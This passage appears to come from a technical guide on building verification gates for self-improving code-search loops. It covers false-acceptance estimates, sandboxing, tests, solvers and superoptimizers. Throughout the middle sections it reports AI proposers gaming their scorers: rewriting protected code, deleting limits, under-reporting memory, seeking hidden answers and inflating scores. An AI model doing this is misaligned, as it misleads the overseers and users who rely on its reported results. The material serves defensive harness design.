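Both patterns occur with real judges. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of eight language-model judges. Going from one call to nine multiplied the acceptance rate of wrong answers by 1.05 and that of right answers by 1.03, and the final success rate hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points. The proof assumes that the answers to a given problem are independent of one another, but near-duplicate proposals from a search loop would not be.

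Unlike a majority vote, requiring every check to pass can never raise F, although each additional check may reject more real improvements.

### Errors that the verifier does not detect

In a loop, a blind spot has lasting effects. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, studied a system in which a small language model answers questions and a stronger model accepts or rejects each answer. When it rejects one, a teacher model supplies a better answer, and the small model trains on these corrections. Training therefore acts directly only on errors that the verifier detects. If the small model initially gets a share q<sub>0</sub> of questions wrong, and the verifier accepts a share β<sub>0</sub> of the wrong answers, the error that users receive should settle near

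q<sub>0</sub> × β<sub>0</sub>

For example, if a model answers 40 percent of questions wrongly and its verifier accepts 30 percent of those wrong answers, about 12 percent of questions would still get wrong answers however long the loop ran. Similarly, in a loop that edits code, once a faulty change has passed the gate and become part of the incumbent, the harness does not reward later proposals for fixing it.

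The estimate assumes that the blind spot and the mix of questions stay the same, and that learning from detected errors does not reduce undetected ones. The last assumption is too pessimistic. In a simulation, the formula predicted a remaining error of 33 percent, but the loop reached 25 percent because some of what it learned also applied to undetected errors. With a perfect verifier, the error fell to zero. The researchers could not test the prediction on real language models because training on the corrections made the small models worse.

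The paper's most useful measurement comes from those failed runs. The error rate estimated through the verifier stayed near 3 percent while the true rate moved between 14 and 32 percent, so someone watching only the verifier's figures would not have noticed the model getting worse. These figures come from a single training run, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

The verifier also missed a larger share of mistakes from more capable models, although those models make fewer mistakes overall. It passed 12 percent of wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55 percent of those from one with 14 billion. Iyengar found the same pattern with fixed programming tests, where 1.5 percent of wrong programs from the weak Vicuna-7B passed, compared with 31 percent of those from GPT-4o.

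This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models have a higher "false positive rate", because they use the term for the share of passing programs that are wrong, which depends on p as well as F. Suppose the weak model solves 10 percent of tasks and the strong one 87 percent. With the two values of F above and tests that accept every correct program, about 12 percent of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, against 4 percent of the strong model's. A better proposer can therefore increase the share of kept changes that are real even as F rises, but a value of F measured with the old proposer no longer applies.

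Stronger verification shrinks the blind spot, but it can also reject correct answers or require more computation. On hard math problems, Rajput and colleagues used better verifiers to reduce the share of wrong answers that passed from 42 percent to between 5 and 9 percent. But one of these verifiers rejected 46 percent of all answers when only 39 percent were wrong, so it also rejected some correct ones. In the simulation, four verifiers with independent blind spots cut the remaining error from 25 to 14 percent but required four times as many verification calls.

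Random errors behave differently from blind spots, because averaging reduces them. Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, derives a condition for how much random error a self-improving system can tolerate, called the variance inequality. The system improves on average if

ρ > (ηL ÷ 2) × (ρ² + 1/SNR<sub>G</sub> + 1/SNR<sub>V</sub>)

Here ρ measures how well the system's updates line up with true improvement, η is the size of each update, and L limits how sharply the true score can curve. The last two terms contain the signal-to-noise ratios of the generator, which produces the attempts, and of the verifier. If ρ is 0.8 and ηL is 0.5, these two terms can add up to at most 2.56. With a generator ratio of 0.5, the generator's term is 2, so the verifier's ratio must be at least about 1.8. With a generator ratio of 0.35, the generator's term alone exceeds the limit, and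 the condition fails for any verifier unless the updates become smaller.

Chojecki uses this inequality to explain why models rarely improve by checking their own work. The same model supplies both noise terms, so both are large. This fits the Mirror Loop result that models revising their own answers soon only reworded them. However, the inequality is a sufficient condition, so a system that violates it may still improve. It also assumes small steps on a smooth score, which fits model training better than a loop that rewrites code in jumps. Most importantly, it assumes that systematic errors, such as blind spots, are negligible.

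### What a guarantee can cover

An ideal gate would keep every real improvement and nothing else. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no automatic gate that always reaches a verdict can do this for all possible programs. If the incumbent fails some task, a classical theorem about programs that refer to their own code guarantees that there is a proposal that runs the gate on itself, then fails the task if the gate accepts it and succeeds if the gate rejects it. The gate must therefore either accept a proposal that is no improvement or reject one that is.

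The problem remains even if the search procedure only has to find one improvement among many proposals, or if the gate makes random choices and may be wrong up to a third of the time on any proposal. Keeping the gate secret makes the troublesome proposal harder to construct, but that proposal still exists, and a proposer can gradually learn how the gate behaves from its verdicts. The theorem does not cover human reviewers.

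The result rules out only a gate that is perfect on every conceivable proposal. It doesn't cover error rates on the proposals a particular loop produces. Either half of the goal is easy to reach alone, since a gate can get an F of zero by rejecting everything or a T of 100 percent by accepting everything. A more useful compromise is to accept a change only with a formal proof that it is an improvement. This gate never accepts a false improvement, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many real ones.

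Limiting running time and the number of proposals restores the full guarantee, because the gate can then run every proposal up to the time limit and compare the scores. The self-referring trick fails because the proposal would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes longer than the proposal's time limit. But the guarantee covers only the score within that limit.

Moser and colleagues use a chain of updates to show how measured and true scores can diverge. In a small version, a program solves all ten of its tasks, but too slowly to finish any within the time limit, so its measured score is 0. The first update makes the program fast enough on one task but breaks another, so the measured score rises to 1 while the true number of solved tasks falls to 9. After five such updates, the measured score is 5 and the program solves only five tasks. The gate accepted each update because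 it did raise the measured score. They propose occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit. Autoresearch is exposed to the same problem because its training runs last only five minutes.

*TAME* (2026) describes another option, a method called SGM that guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the loop accepts no harmful changes during a run. It does this by dividing one allowance for error among all the rounds. Another method, TRUST, lets each accepted update reduce performance by up to a small margin, so losses can accumulate. For example, 20 updates that each lose 0.5 percent produce a total loss of almost 10 percent.

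Spreading a fixed allowance over many rounds forces F down, which usually lowers T as well. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, calculates this effect for a gate that sorts safe changes from unsafe ones by features that overlap. With an allowance of one expected false acceptance over a million rounds, the gate would accept at most about 87 of a million safe changes, compared with 500,000 for a verifier based on formal bounds. The difference depends heavily on the overlap. The figure of 87 corresponds to two bell curves with centers one standard deviation apart. At three standard deviations, the same calculation gives about 40,000.

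### Measuring F with known-bad proposals

All of these results take T, F or p as given, and builders rarely know any of them. The log supplies only the overall acceptance rate, a. Since a = pT + (1 − p)F, anyone who has measured T and F can solve for the missing number:

p = (a − F) ÷ (T − F)

Small errors in F have large effects on the estimate. In the opening example, a is 6.7 percent, F is 5 percent, and 27 percent of the kept changes are real. Setting F at 4 percent would raise the estimate to 42 percent, and setting it at 6 percent would lower it to 11 percent.

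Researchers can measure F directly by submitting known bad proposals to the gate and counting how many it accepts. For the sorting function, these might include a version that only renames variables, one that drops repeated numbers, and one that is fast on short lists but fails on long ones. The test should use a copy of the harness so that none of these proposals can become the incumbent. Researchers can measure T similarly, by undoing improvements that independent tests have confirmed and resubmitting them.

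Estimating F precisely enough can take hundreds of planted proposals. If 3 out of 200 pass, the estimate of F is 1.5 percent, but the 95 percent range runs from about 0.5 to 4.3 percent, which includes the break-even point of 1.8 percent. If none of n pass, F is probably below 3/n. Showing that F is under 1.8 percent takes more than 160 planted proposals with none accepted, and showing that it is under 0.5 percent takes about 600. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) reports a gate that caught all five deliberately broken models. This is good evidence that its checks detect those faults, but with only five models, F could still be as high as 45 percent.

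The planted proposals also have to resemble the proposer's own mistakes. Suppose 90 percent of a loop's bad proposals are harmless edits that pass 1 percent of the time, and 10 percent contain subtle faults that pass 40 percent of the time. The true F is 4.9 percent, but a test that planted only harmless edits would estimate it at 1 percent. Rajput and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring F on errors the model really made, using questions with known answers that they withhold from the verifier. A builder can similarly have people check a random sample of proposals, including rejected ones.

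A gate can also accept a useless change when it is bundled with useful ones. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) tested a loop that adds rules to an agent's scaffold to prevent failures. One of the rules targeted a failure that had never happened. The gate rejected this rule when it arrived alone, but in 2 of 60 runs the rule got in with a bundle of real fixes because the bundle improved the score. When the gate required a confirmed failure for each rule, the useless rule never got in and the real fixes still did. A test of the gate should therefore include bad changes bundled with good ones.

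Some gates fail even without a clever proposal to exploit them. *From Software Factory to Solution Factory* (2026) found that gates in an agent pipeline repeatedly failed without warning on inputs with more than one item, extra spaces or different line endings. It recommends a tester that did not write the gate. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026), which covers automated research on trading strategies, plants cases where the truth is known and compares the gate with random admission as a control. Even a gate that looks strict has T equal to F if it does no better than chance.

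Even a careful estimate goes out of date, because proposers adapt to the gate. An agent that reads earlier verdicts may learn which kinds of changes pass, and some agents attack the scoring itself. F can also change without any adaptation, for example when a lucky measurement sets too high a score for the next proposals to beat (the winner's curse). Iyengar's results suggest that resetting the pass threshold is a partial remedy for verifiers that give a numerical score. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 scoring models passed a stronger model's wrong answers more often than a weaker model's. Only 9 of 19 did so after the threshold was reset so that 90 percent of each answering model's right answers passed. Pass-or-fail tests have no threshold to adjust, so a builder who changes the proposer has to measure F again and, if it has risen, write better tests.

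## Restricting what the agent may propose, edit and return

A harness can detect some bad proposals without measuring their performance. It can check the form of a proposal, the code it changes and the output of its program, and it can keep the agent from accessing the scoring process. Each check takes little computing and lowers the false acceptance rate only for the faults it covers. Several loops from 2025 and 2026 lacked one of these checks, so programs that skipped part of their task received high scores.

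### The form of the proposal

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, ran a search where a schema check would be useful. A language model that reads a long text stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache, which can take up more memory than the model itself. Each program in the search chose which tokens' results to keep. Its score was the model's accuracy on RULER, a set of tasks that mostly involve finding information in long texts. For a loop like this, a schema might require four fields:

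```yaml
idea:    20 to 300 characters of text
parent:  the ID of a program in the log
file:    policy.py (no other path)
edits:   1 to 10 replacements, each with the old and the new text
```

This invented schema rejects a proposal that states no idea, builds on a program that does not exist, or names the benchmark file. But a schema check tests only a proposal's form, so this one would accept the idea "favor the most recent tokens" with edits that favor the oldest ones.

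Passing such a check is therefore weak evidence of quality. In the KV cache study, nearly every proposal that the search tool could read passed the first check, which covered syntax and imports. A short run on a small part of RULER then eliminated 60 to 70 percent of them. In one long run, only about 12 percent of proposals passed every stage, and early rejections cut computation to roughly an eighth.

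A strict format can also limit which models can act as the proposer. The researchers wanted to try a second model in that role but dropped it because the tool could not read its edits. A builder should require only the fields that a later step uses.

The harness can also either discard a malformed or failed proposal or return it to the model with the error message. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Let the Barbarians In* that returning it can help. They applied several search tools to ten problems in computer systems, such as scheduling cloud jobs. When they let the model repair failed programs, it turned one that had timed out after 600 seconds into one that finished in 2.6 seconds and was the best program of that search run.

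### The files and code regions it may change

Autoresearch lets its agent edit only one file, and Bonetto's processor harness kept agents out of the tests and scoring code. AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open-source tool modeled on it, use markers to restrict edits to parts of a file. In an example from Google Cloud's *Define the search space and decision variables*, the markers enclose the function that tunes a model but not the code that prepares the data.

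Markers protect code only if the harness enforces them. OpenEvolve neither rejected edits outside the markers nor gave the model the rule against them, though Poudel and colleagues had assumed it enforced the markers. At iteration 1264 of a long run, the model rewrote a protected function that was supposed to select the highest-scoring tokens so that it returned every token. A cache that keeps everything loses no accuracy, so the program scored 95.6, about the same as the uncompressed model. It displaced the run's best real result, a program from iteration 1073 that had scored 90.7. The researchers estimate that about ten lines of code would make OpenEvolve reject such edits.

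Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* advises AlphaEvolve users to check that code outside the markers has not changed. A builder can also copy only the text between the markers into a clean version of the file before each run, so edits elsewhere have no effect.

Neither method controls what the permitted code does when it runs. In Python, running code can replace one function with another. Google Cloud therefore recommends scanning each proposal for operations that make tampering easier, such as `eval`, `exec` and `setattr`, and for modules such as `os` and `sys`. A list of forbidden operations stops only the kinds of tampering that its writer thought of, and it also rejects legitimate programs that use those operations.

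### Small edits or whole files

The proposer can return either a few replacements or a complete new file. Cheng and colleagues found that complete files led to more frequent and subtler reward hacking. In a problem about placing models on GPUs, one program deleted the variable that held the memory limit, then caught and ignored the resulting error, so the limit no longer applied. In another problem, the model was supposed to change only the function that chooses routes for sending data to several cloud locations at the lowest cost. Given the whole file, it left out part of the data and cut the cost by 90 percent.

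The paper doesn't show how large the effect is, because it gives no rates for the two kinds of edit. It attributes some of the advantage of small edits to the markers, since the memory limit could lie outside the editable region. But the memory-limit case came from OpenEvolve, and Poudel and colleagues found that version 0.5.1 of that tool also applied small edits outside the markers. If the earlier experiments had the same gap, small edits made tampering less likely without preventing it. Limiting the number of changed lines would not close the gap either, since removing only five characters was enough to make the KV cache program keep everything.

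Rewriting whole files makes it easier to change a program's structure. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with small edits and moving to rewrites when the search needs more variety, after removing any code the model has no reason to change.

### The form and size of the output

An output assertion is a line of code that stops the evaluation if a result breaks a stated rule. Suppose a KV cache program has to discard 88 percent of a text with 4,096 tokens. It should return the positions of the 491 tokens it keeps, and three assertions can check them:

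```python
assert len(kept) == budget                    # the right number of tokens
assert len(set(kept)) == len(kept)            # no token listed twice
assert all(0 <= i < n_tokens for i in kept)   # only tokens that exist
```

The evaluator in the KV cache study originally lacked the first of these. In two runs of 500 iterations, the winning programs returned every position and scored 95.6, against 95.7 for the uncompressed model. The close match made the researchers suspicious, so they added the one-line assertion, corrected the two programs and ran them again. The scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0, both below the 69.2 scored by ChunkKV, an existing method designed by people. The project's best policy, from a different run, scored 84.6.

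Requiring an exact number of tokens does not suit every design. That best policy keeps or discards tokens in chunks of 20. On the text above it would keep 24 chunks, or at most 480 tokens, and the first assertion would reject it. For such policies, Poudel and colleagues let the chunk-selection code determine how many tokens to keep, which is safe only if the model cannot change that code. An upper limit of the budget plus one chunk, here 511 tokens, would accept the chunked policy and still reject a program that kept all 4,096.

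A list of the right length can also have the wrong content. Some language models consist of many subnetworks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Cheng and colleagues searched for programs that place copies of the experts on GPUs so that every GPU has a similar amount of work. One program scored high for balance by giving zero weight to 97 percent of the experts. They fixed this by requiring at least one copy of each expert.

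Assertions fail in a different way when the program supplies the number under test. In *VULCAN*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) had a model write rules for removing objects from a full cache. Each program reported how much memory it needed to track an object, and the simulator used that figure to decide whether another object would fit. Several programs, including the one with the highest score, reported 16 bytes but used up to 40. If each object were 100 bytes and tracking it took the full 40, the simulator would count 116 bytes per object instead of 140, and the cache could hold about 21 percent more than its capacity. A limit on the reported number would not reveal this, because 16 bytes is a plausible value, so the harness has to measure the memory itself.

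When an assertion fails, the harness can reject the program or subtract a penalty from its score. A penalty may be too small. Taking ten points off the program that kept every token would have left it at 85.6, still ahead of the best real policy. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* recommends keeping correctness as a hard gate outside the score. Cheng and colleagues prefer to give invalid programs a low score instead of zero, because they may contain code that helps later proposals. A harness can keep the hard gate and preserve that code by storing a rejected program with its error message but never letting it become the incumbent.

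### Keeping the scoring process out of reach

An agent that can edit the scoring code or read the test answers can defeat all of these checks. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents can build other agents, and kept the scoring code and answers in a separate container from the agent's workspace. The agent submits a program with one required method and never sees its final test score while it works. The researchers found that strong optimization pressure led some agents to look for hidden answers.

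The scoring code has to be kept separate from the proposed program as well as from the agent that wrote it. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) explains that, in the commercial version of AlphaEvolve, the evaluator runs on the customer's machines. The model that proposes changes therefore has no direct access to the scoring code, but its program may run alongside that code. It is safer to run the program in its own process, with the test inputs but not the answers, and calculate the score from its output in a second process. A separate container or machine gives stronger protection but takes longer to set up and run.

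The harness also needs a time limit, or one endless program can block the queue. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* recommends stopping programs after 30 minutes at most and giving those that time out a severe penalty score. It also suggests running deliberately broken functions through the evaluator before the search begins, to confirm that it handles compiler errors and infinite loops.

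Separate working copies, such as those in Bonetto's harness, offer much less protection. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, gave each agent its own copy, but every copy still contained the evaluation code. The task was to fit 26 circles into a unit square and maximize the sum of their radii. A reviewing agent flagged 7.8 percent of the stronger model's programs as exploiting the scorer in one setup and 16.6 percent in another, but none of the weaker model's programs.

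Without the reviewer, some of the stronger model's programs scored more than 10 billion. The circles' total area cannot exceed 1, so the sum of their radii cannot exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. An assertion with that limit would have rejected these scores, but it would not have caught a false score of 2.64, which would look like a small improvement on AlphaEvolve's 2.635.

### What a narrow boundary excludes

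Dwivedula and colleagues measured how much a tight boundary can limit improvement. They gave models different amounts of freedom to write cache rules and compared the results with first-in, first-out (FIFO), which removes the object that has been in the cache longest. The table shows the range of the best rule's improvement over FIFO across ten records of real storage traffic. Two of the searches started from an existing rule, either FIFO or LRU, which removes the object that has gone unused longest.

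| What the model could write | Improvement over FIFO | Problems found |
|---|---|---|
| The whole rule, in an evolutionary search | 1.2 to 13.7% | Under-reported memory, corrected before this measurement |
| The whole rule, as an agent with access to the code | 0.2 to 23% | 4 of 10 programs changed read-only counters; one had a memory bug |
| The final choice among eight objects picked by LRU | 0.05 to 7.8% | None |
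| The final choice among eight objects picked by FIFO | 0.01 to 0.19% | None |

The narrow interface removed the violations but also nearly all of the benefit. Unmodified LRU already improves on FIFO by 0.04 to 7.5 percent, so the model had added almost nothing to it. But giving the model more freedom introduced faults that testing alone could miss, such as the memory bug, which the tests never triggered.

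Vulcan, the researchers' own system, falls between these extremes. The model writes a function that either calculates one value, such as how many servers to run, or scores each candidate so the system can rank them. Trusted code stores the history and supplies averages and percentiles. It also manages the memory, so the function does not report its own memory use.

The model writes these functions in Anvil, a small language without pointers, memory allocation, recursion or unlimited loops. Every valid Anvil program is therefore free of memory errors and leaks and eventually stops, provided that the trusted functions it calls meet the same conditions. This guarantee is stronger than a list of forbidden operations can give, because the language includes only what its designers allowed. It does not ensure that a rule is good or that the simulator scoring it is accurate.

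The restrictions did not always reduce performance. On a problem of scheduling jobs on cheap but unreliable cloud servers, Vulcan's rule saved 1.7 times as much as the rule from an unrestricted search with the same number of iterations. When the scheduler also had to choose among regions, Vulcan's rule saved about 7 percent less than the unrestricted one. Each figure seems to come from a single search per method, so either difference could be partly luck. The information available within the restrictions had a larger effect. In the single-region problem, Vulcan saved 2.6 times as much with access to the stored history as without it.

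The KV cache study also suggests that a smaller editable region can work better if it contains the right inputs. In five early runs, no program used the three signals behind the project's best policy, although the documentation listed them, and the best honest scores stayed below 74. The researchers then narrowed the editable region to the scoring formula and made the signals required inputs, and the next run reached 90.1. That was only one run, and it changed two things at once.

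Setting up such a boundary in Vulcan took 62 to 104 lines of code per problem and a decision about which 3 to 11 measurements to supply, but one 74-line template worked for 32 different cache setups.

Some designs do not fit within the boundary set for the agent's edits. In the multi-region problem, one function decides whether to move a job and another then picks the destination, so the program cannot base the decision to move on finding an unusually good region. Cheng and colleagues found in late 2025 that changes across several modules remained difficult for search tools. They attributed this to the models' limited ability to reason over many files, and newer models may be better at it. A builder can start with a narrow boundary and generous inputs, then widen the boundary when progress stops and someone can name a promising change that it forbids.

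## Building the correctness gate: tests, reference comparisons and proofs

The correctness gate is meant to catch proposals that have the right form, change only permitted code and return output of the right size, but compute wrong answers. It can be anything from a few worked examples that run in milliseconds to a formal proof of millions of lines, and stronger gates generally take more effort per proposal. Program repair and superoptimization, two older kinds of automated software design, show how much the choice of gate matters. Both searched among mostly worthless programs, but most of the repairs that passed their gate were wrong, while a later superoptimizer could prove its results equivalent to the original code.

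### Example tests and the repairs that overfit them

An example test runs the program on one fixed input and compares the result with an answer worked out beforehand. For the sorting function, the test might check that 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3. Such tests are easy to write and usually fast, but they cover only the inputs their author thought of. A function that stored the answers to all the tests and returned every other list unsorted would pass.

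Automatic program repair relied on gates of this kind. A repair system starts with a program that fails at least one test and searches for a change that makes the whole suite pass. GenProg, an influential early system, proposes changes largely at random. According to *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018), it deletes, adds and replaces pieces of code, favors places where the test results point to a fault, and copies any code it inserts from elsewhere in the same program.

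Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the test suite, and correct only if it fixes the bug. In 2015 Qi and colleagues re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar systems on a benchmark of 105 defects. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) gives their counts, and the last column is calculated from those counts.

| System | Defects with a correct patch | Defects with only a plausible, wrong patch | Share of patched defects with a wrong patch |
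|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 2 | 16 | 89% |
| RSRepair | 2 | 8 | 80% |
| AE | 3 | 24 | 89% |

Most of the plausible patches, including all the correct ones, were equivalent to a single change that deleted functionality. Suppose a program crashes on image files with a damaged header, and the test suite contains one such file and several normal images. Deleting the code that reads the header stops the crash. If no test checks the information in the header, the patched program passes the suite even though it has lost a feature.

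Qi and colleagues built Kali, which can only remove or skip code, to test how well deletion alone would work. It produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg, RSRepair or AE, according to *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019). Under that gate, the older systems' ability to add and replace code did not give them more correct patches than Kali. Deletion is occasionally the right repair. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) describes a bug in a PHP string-comparison function where Kali's patch had the same effect as the developers' fix, which removed an entire `if` statement.

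Part of the problem lay in the harness code. Qi and colleagues found errors in the scripts that ran the tests, which had led the systems to accept some patches that failed the suite. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* summarizes work by a second group, which found that overfitted patches often break functionality that the suite barely tests, and that suites covering more of the code lead to better patches.

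GenProg, RSRepair and AE were also limited in the patches they could propose. Two later systems, SPR and Prophet, found correct patches for some of the defects the three had failed to repair, and none of the three could have generated those patches. For such a defect, the share of proposals that are real improvements (p) may be zero, in which case every patch that passes is false and a longer search only raises the chance of finding one.

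Kali is still useful for testing the tests. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* reimplements it for Java because it exposes weak test suites. Someone building a harness can look for weak tests in the same way, by deleting one piece of the incumbent at a time and submitting each result to a copy of the gate. If a deletion passes, either the code was unnecessary or no test depends on it. The deletions are also a convenient source of planted bad proposals for estimating the false acceptance rate (F).

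### Random inputs, properties and reference programs

Random testing replaces the fixed inputs with generated ones. If a fault appears on a share q of the generated inputs, n tests miss it with probability

(1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

A set of 1,000 random tests will miss a fault that affects one input in 10,000 about 90 percent of the time. Running 30,000 tests reduces that to 5 percent and takes half a minute at a millisecond per test. Using fresh inputs for every proposal also prevents a program from passing with stored answers.

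The value of q depends on how the harness generates inputs. Suppose a faulty sorting function drops repeated numbers, and each test sorts ten random 32-bit integers. Only about one such list in 95 million contains a repeat, so the function would pass almost any practical number of tests. If the numbers instead range from 1 to 20, 93 percent of lists contain a repeat and the first few tests expose the fault. A good generator is therefore designed to produce repeats, empty lists, extreme values and sizes on both sides of any point where the program switches methods.

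A generated input has no known correct answer, so the harness needs another way to judge the output. A property test checks a rule that every correct output obeys. The two checks in the sorting example, for order and for matching contents, are property tests, and together they cover everything a sort must do. Few programs have such a short and complete list of properties. For a program that reads complicated files, the only property that is easy to check may be that it does not crash. Most fuzz testing (running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs) looks for crashes, but many incorrect programs never crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behavior that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

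A reference implementation avoids the need to list properties. The harness gives the proposal and a trusted program the same input and compares their outputs, as Bonetto's co-simulation did for the processor. This adds roughly one run per test, or less if the harness reuses inputs and stores the reference's answers. The comparison misses faults on inputs the generator does not produce and any error the proposal shares with the reference.

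The correctness gate can also reject good proposals. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding the last two first gives 0.6. A faster program that changes the order of additions can therefore fail an exact comparison, so the harness has to allow a small difference. It should measure that difference against the original program rather than the current best version. Otherwise, small differences could add up over many accepted changes.

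### Checking every input with a solver

Tests run the program on particular inputs. A solver instead treats the inputs as unknowns and searches for values that would make the program fail. Bounded model checking, which Bonetto's harness used on the processor, does this up to a fixed limit. For the sorting function, the limit might be eight numbers per list. The check would cover the repeated numbers that the random generator missed, but if the function uses a different method for lists of more than 64 numbers, the check would never reach that code. The work can grow steeply with the limit, so builders usually set the limit by how long they can wait for each proposal to be checked.

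In *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs*, Das, Jha and colleagues check patches with a model checker instead of the test suite that GenProg used. Language models propose repairs to a RISC-V processor based on failing assertions, and the loop accepts a patch only if the checker approves it. The method repaired up to 98 percent of single-line bugs and 93 percent of multi-line bugs. The researchers planted these bugs themselves, and naturally occurring bugs may be harder to repair. If the checker tests patches only against the assertions, it could also accept a patch that removes functionality no assertion covers.

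Equivalence checking determines whether any input makes two programs or circuits produce different results. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025) used it in *RealBench* to measure what tests miss in Verilog circuit designs. They compared designs that GPT-4-Turbo had written for an existing benchmark, RTLLM v2, each with a reference circuit. Of the designs that had passed the benchmark's tests, 44.2 percent failed the equivalence check.

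That figure is the share of passing designs that were wrong, which is different from F. The same model's designs passed those tests 51.3 percent of the time. If the two figures describe the same designs and the tests passed every correct one, 71.4 percent of all designs were wrong, and 22.7 percent were wrong but passed. That makes F about 32 percent, close to the 31 percent that Iyengar found for GPT-4o's wrong programs in software tests. The true rate may be somewhat lower, because comparison with a reference can reject a design that differs from it only in behavior the written description leaves open.

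For their own benchmark, Jin and colleagues wrote tests that run every line of the reference design. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that passed on the benchmark's 60 circuit modules. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of designs passing the tests that the formal check then rejected.

| Model | Passed tests | Also passed formal check | Passing designs rejected |
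|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 9.4% | 4.4% | 53% |
| RTLCoder | 3.4% | 2.0% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 10.9% | 8.8% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.8% | 10.8% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.0% | 7.8% | 3% |
| o1-preview | 13.3% | 13.3% | 0% |

These models are old, and newer ones would certainly pass more often. The gap between the two columns still shows that running every line is a weak standard. A test that adds one pair of numbers runs the addition line, but it may miss a fault that appears only when the sum is too large for the register. The zero for o1-preview is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers ran that model only once per module and only eight of its designs passed. With eight designs, a true rejection rate of 10 percent would produce no rejections about 43 percent of the time.

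Jin and colleagues conclude that only formal verification makes such results reliable, but add that it is slow for large designs. A harness that runs thousands of proposals therefore needs to filter out most of them before they reach the solver.

### How superoptimizers combine tests and equivalence checks

A superoptimizer searches for the shortest or fastest machine code that does the same thing as a given piece of code. Massalin introduced the idea in 1987. According to *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012), Massalin's system tried instruction sequences in order of length and chose the first one that matched the original on a set of test cases, so its gate was a test suite, as in GenProg. It could handle sequences of up to 12 instructions, drawn from only 10 to 15 kinds. A later system by Bansal used the tests only to pick promising candidates, then sent those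 to a verification engine that could prove or disprove that they were equivalent to the original.

Schkufza and colleagues adopted that arrangement for STOKE, whose proposer has no understanding of programs. It replaces part or all of an instruction at random, or swaps two instructions. In one phase of the search it even starts from a random sequence. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) writes the cost that STOKE tries to reduce as

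cost = ω<sub>e</sub> × eq + ω<sub>p</sub> × perf

where eq measures how far the outputs are from the original's, perf estimates the running time, and the two ω values are weights. STOKE normally measures eq by running 32 test cases and counting wrong bits, so a program that is almost right scores better than one that is entirely wrong. The search always moves to a program with a lower cost and sometimes to one with a higher cost, which lets it pass through incorrect programs on the way to better ones.

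Once a program's output matches the original's bit for bit on every test, STOKE translates both programs into logical formulas. A solver then searches for a starting machine state from which the two would produce different results. If one exists, the program is wrong, and that state becomes a new test case. In practice, adding a small number of these cases was enough to make the tests a good predictor of whether the solver would find a difference.

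Running tests before the solver saves a lot of time, because STOKE could run just under 500,000 test cases per second but fewer than 100 equivalence checks per second. For a million proposals, running all 32 tests takes about 64 seconds, while sending every proposal to the solver would take nearly three hours. If one proposal in a thousand passes the tests, checking those with the solver adds only about 10 seconds. STOKE also saves time by stopping a proposal's tests as soon as its errors are bad enough to guarantee rejection.

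For a multiplication routine in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, STOKE found code that ran 1.6 times as fast as a standard compiler's fully optimized code and slightly faster than the version experts wrote by hand. The new code used a different algorithm, which can't be reached from the compiler's version through a sequence of small, correct changes.

GenProg and STOKE both propose mostly useless changes, but the formula for the share of kept changes that are real explains why this led to bad results only for GenProg. Suppose one proposal in a million is right. If the gate accepts 0.1 percent of wrong proposals (F = 0.1 percent), it keeps about a thousand wrong programs for every right one. If F is zero, everything it keeps is right, however rare right proposals are (however small p is). Poor proposals then waste computing time but add no errors to the result.

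The search can still fail to find a correct program. One example from Schkufza and colleagues is a program that rounds a number up to the next power of two. The right answer always has a single 1 among its bits, so a program that always returns zero gets just one bit wrong per test. Its score is nearly perfect and gives the search no guidance toward a correct program. The solver would reject the program, but that does not help the search find a better one.

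An equivalence check can also reject correct programs. STOKE's solver treats 64-bit multiplication as an unknown function that returns the same result for the same inputs, because reasoning about it exactly takes too long. It may therefore reject a program that correctly replaces multiplication by two with a bit shift. Such rejections lower the true acceptance rate (T) but leave F at zero. The method works only on code without loops, and its guarantee holds only if the code follows a simple pattern of memory addresses on the stack.

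GenProg could not have used the same gate, because it repairs programs that are wrong on some inputs, and a correct patch must change the behavior on those inputs. A loop that speeds up existing code can use that code as the reference for every input, but when a loop fixes bugs or adds features, someone has to specify the new behavior.

### Machine-checked proofs

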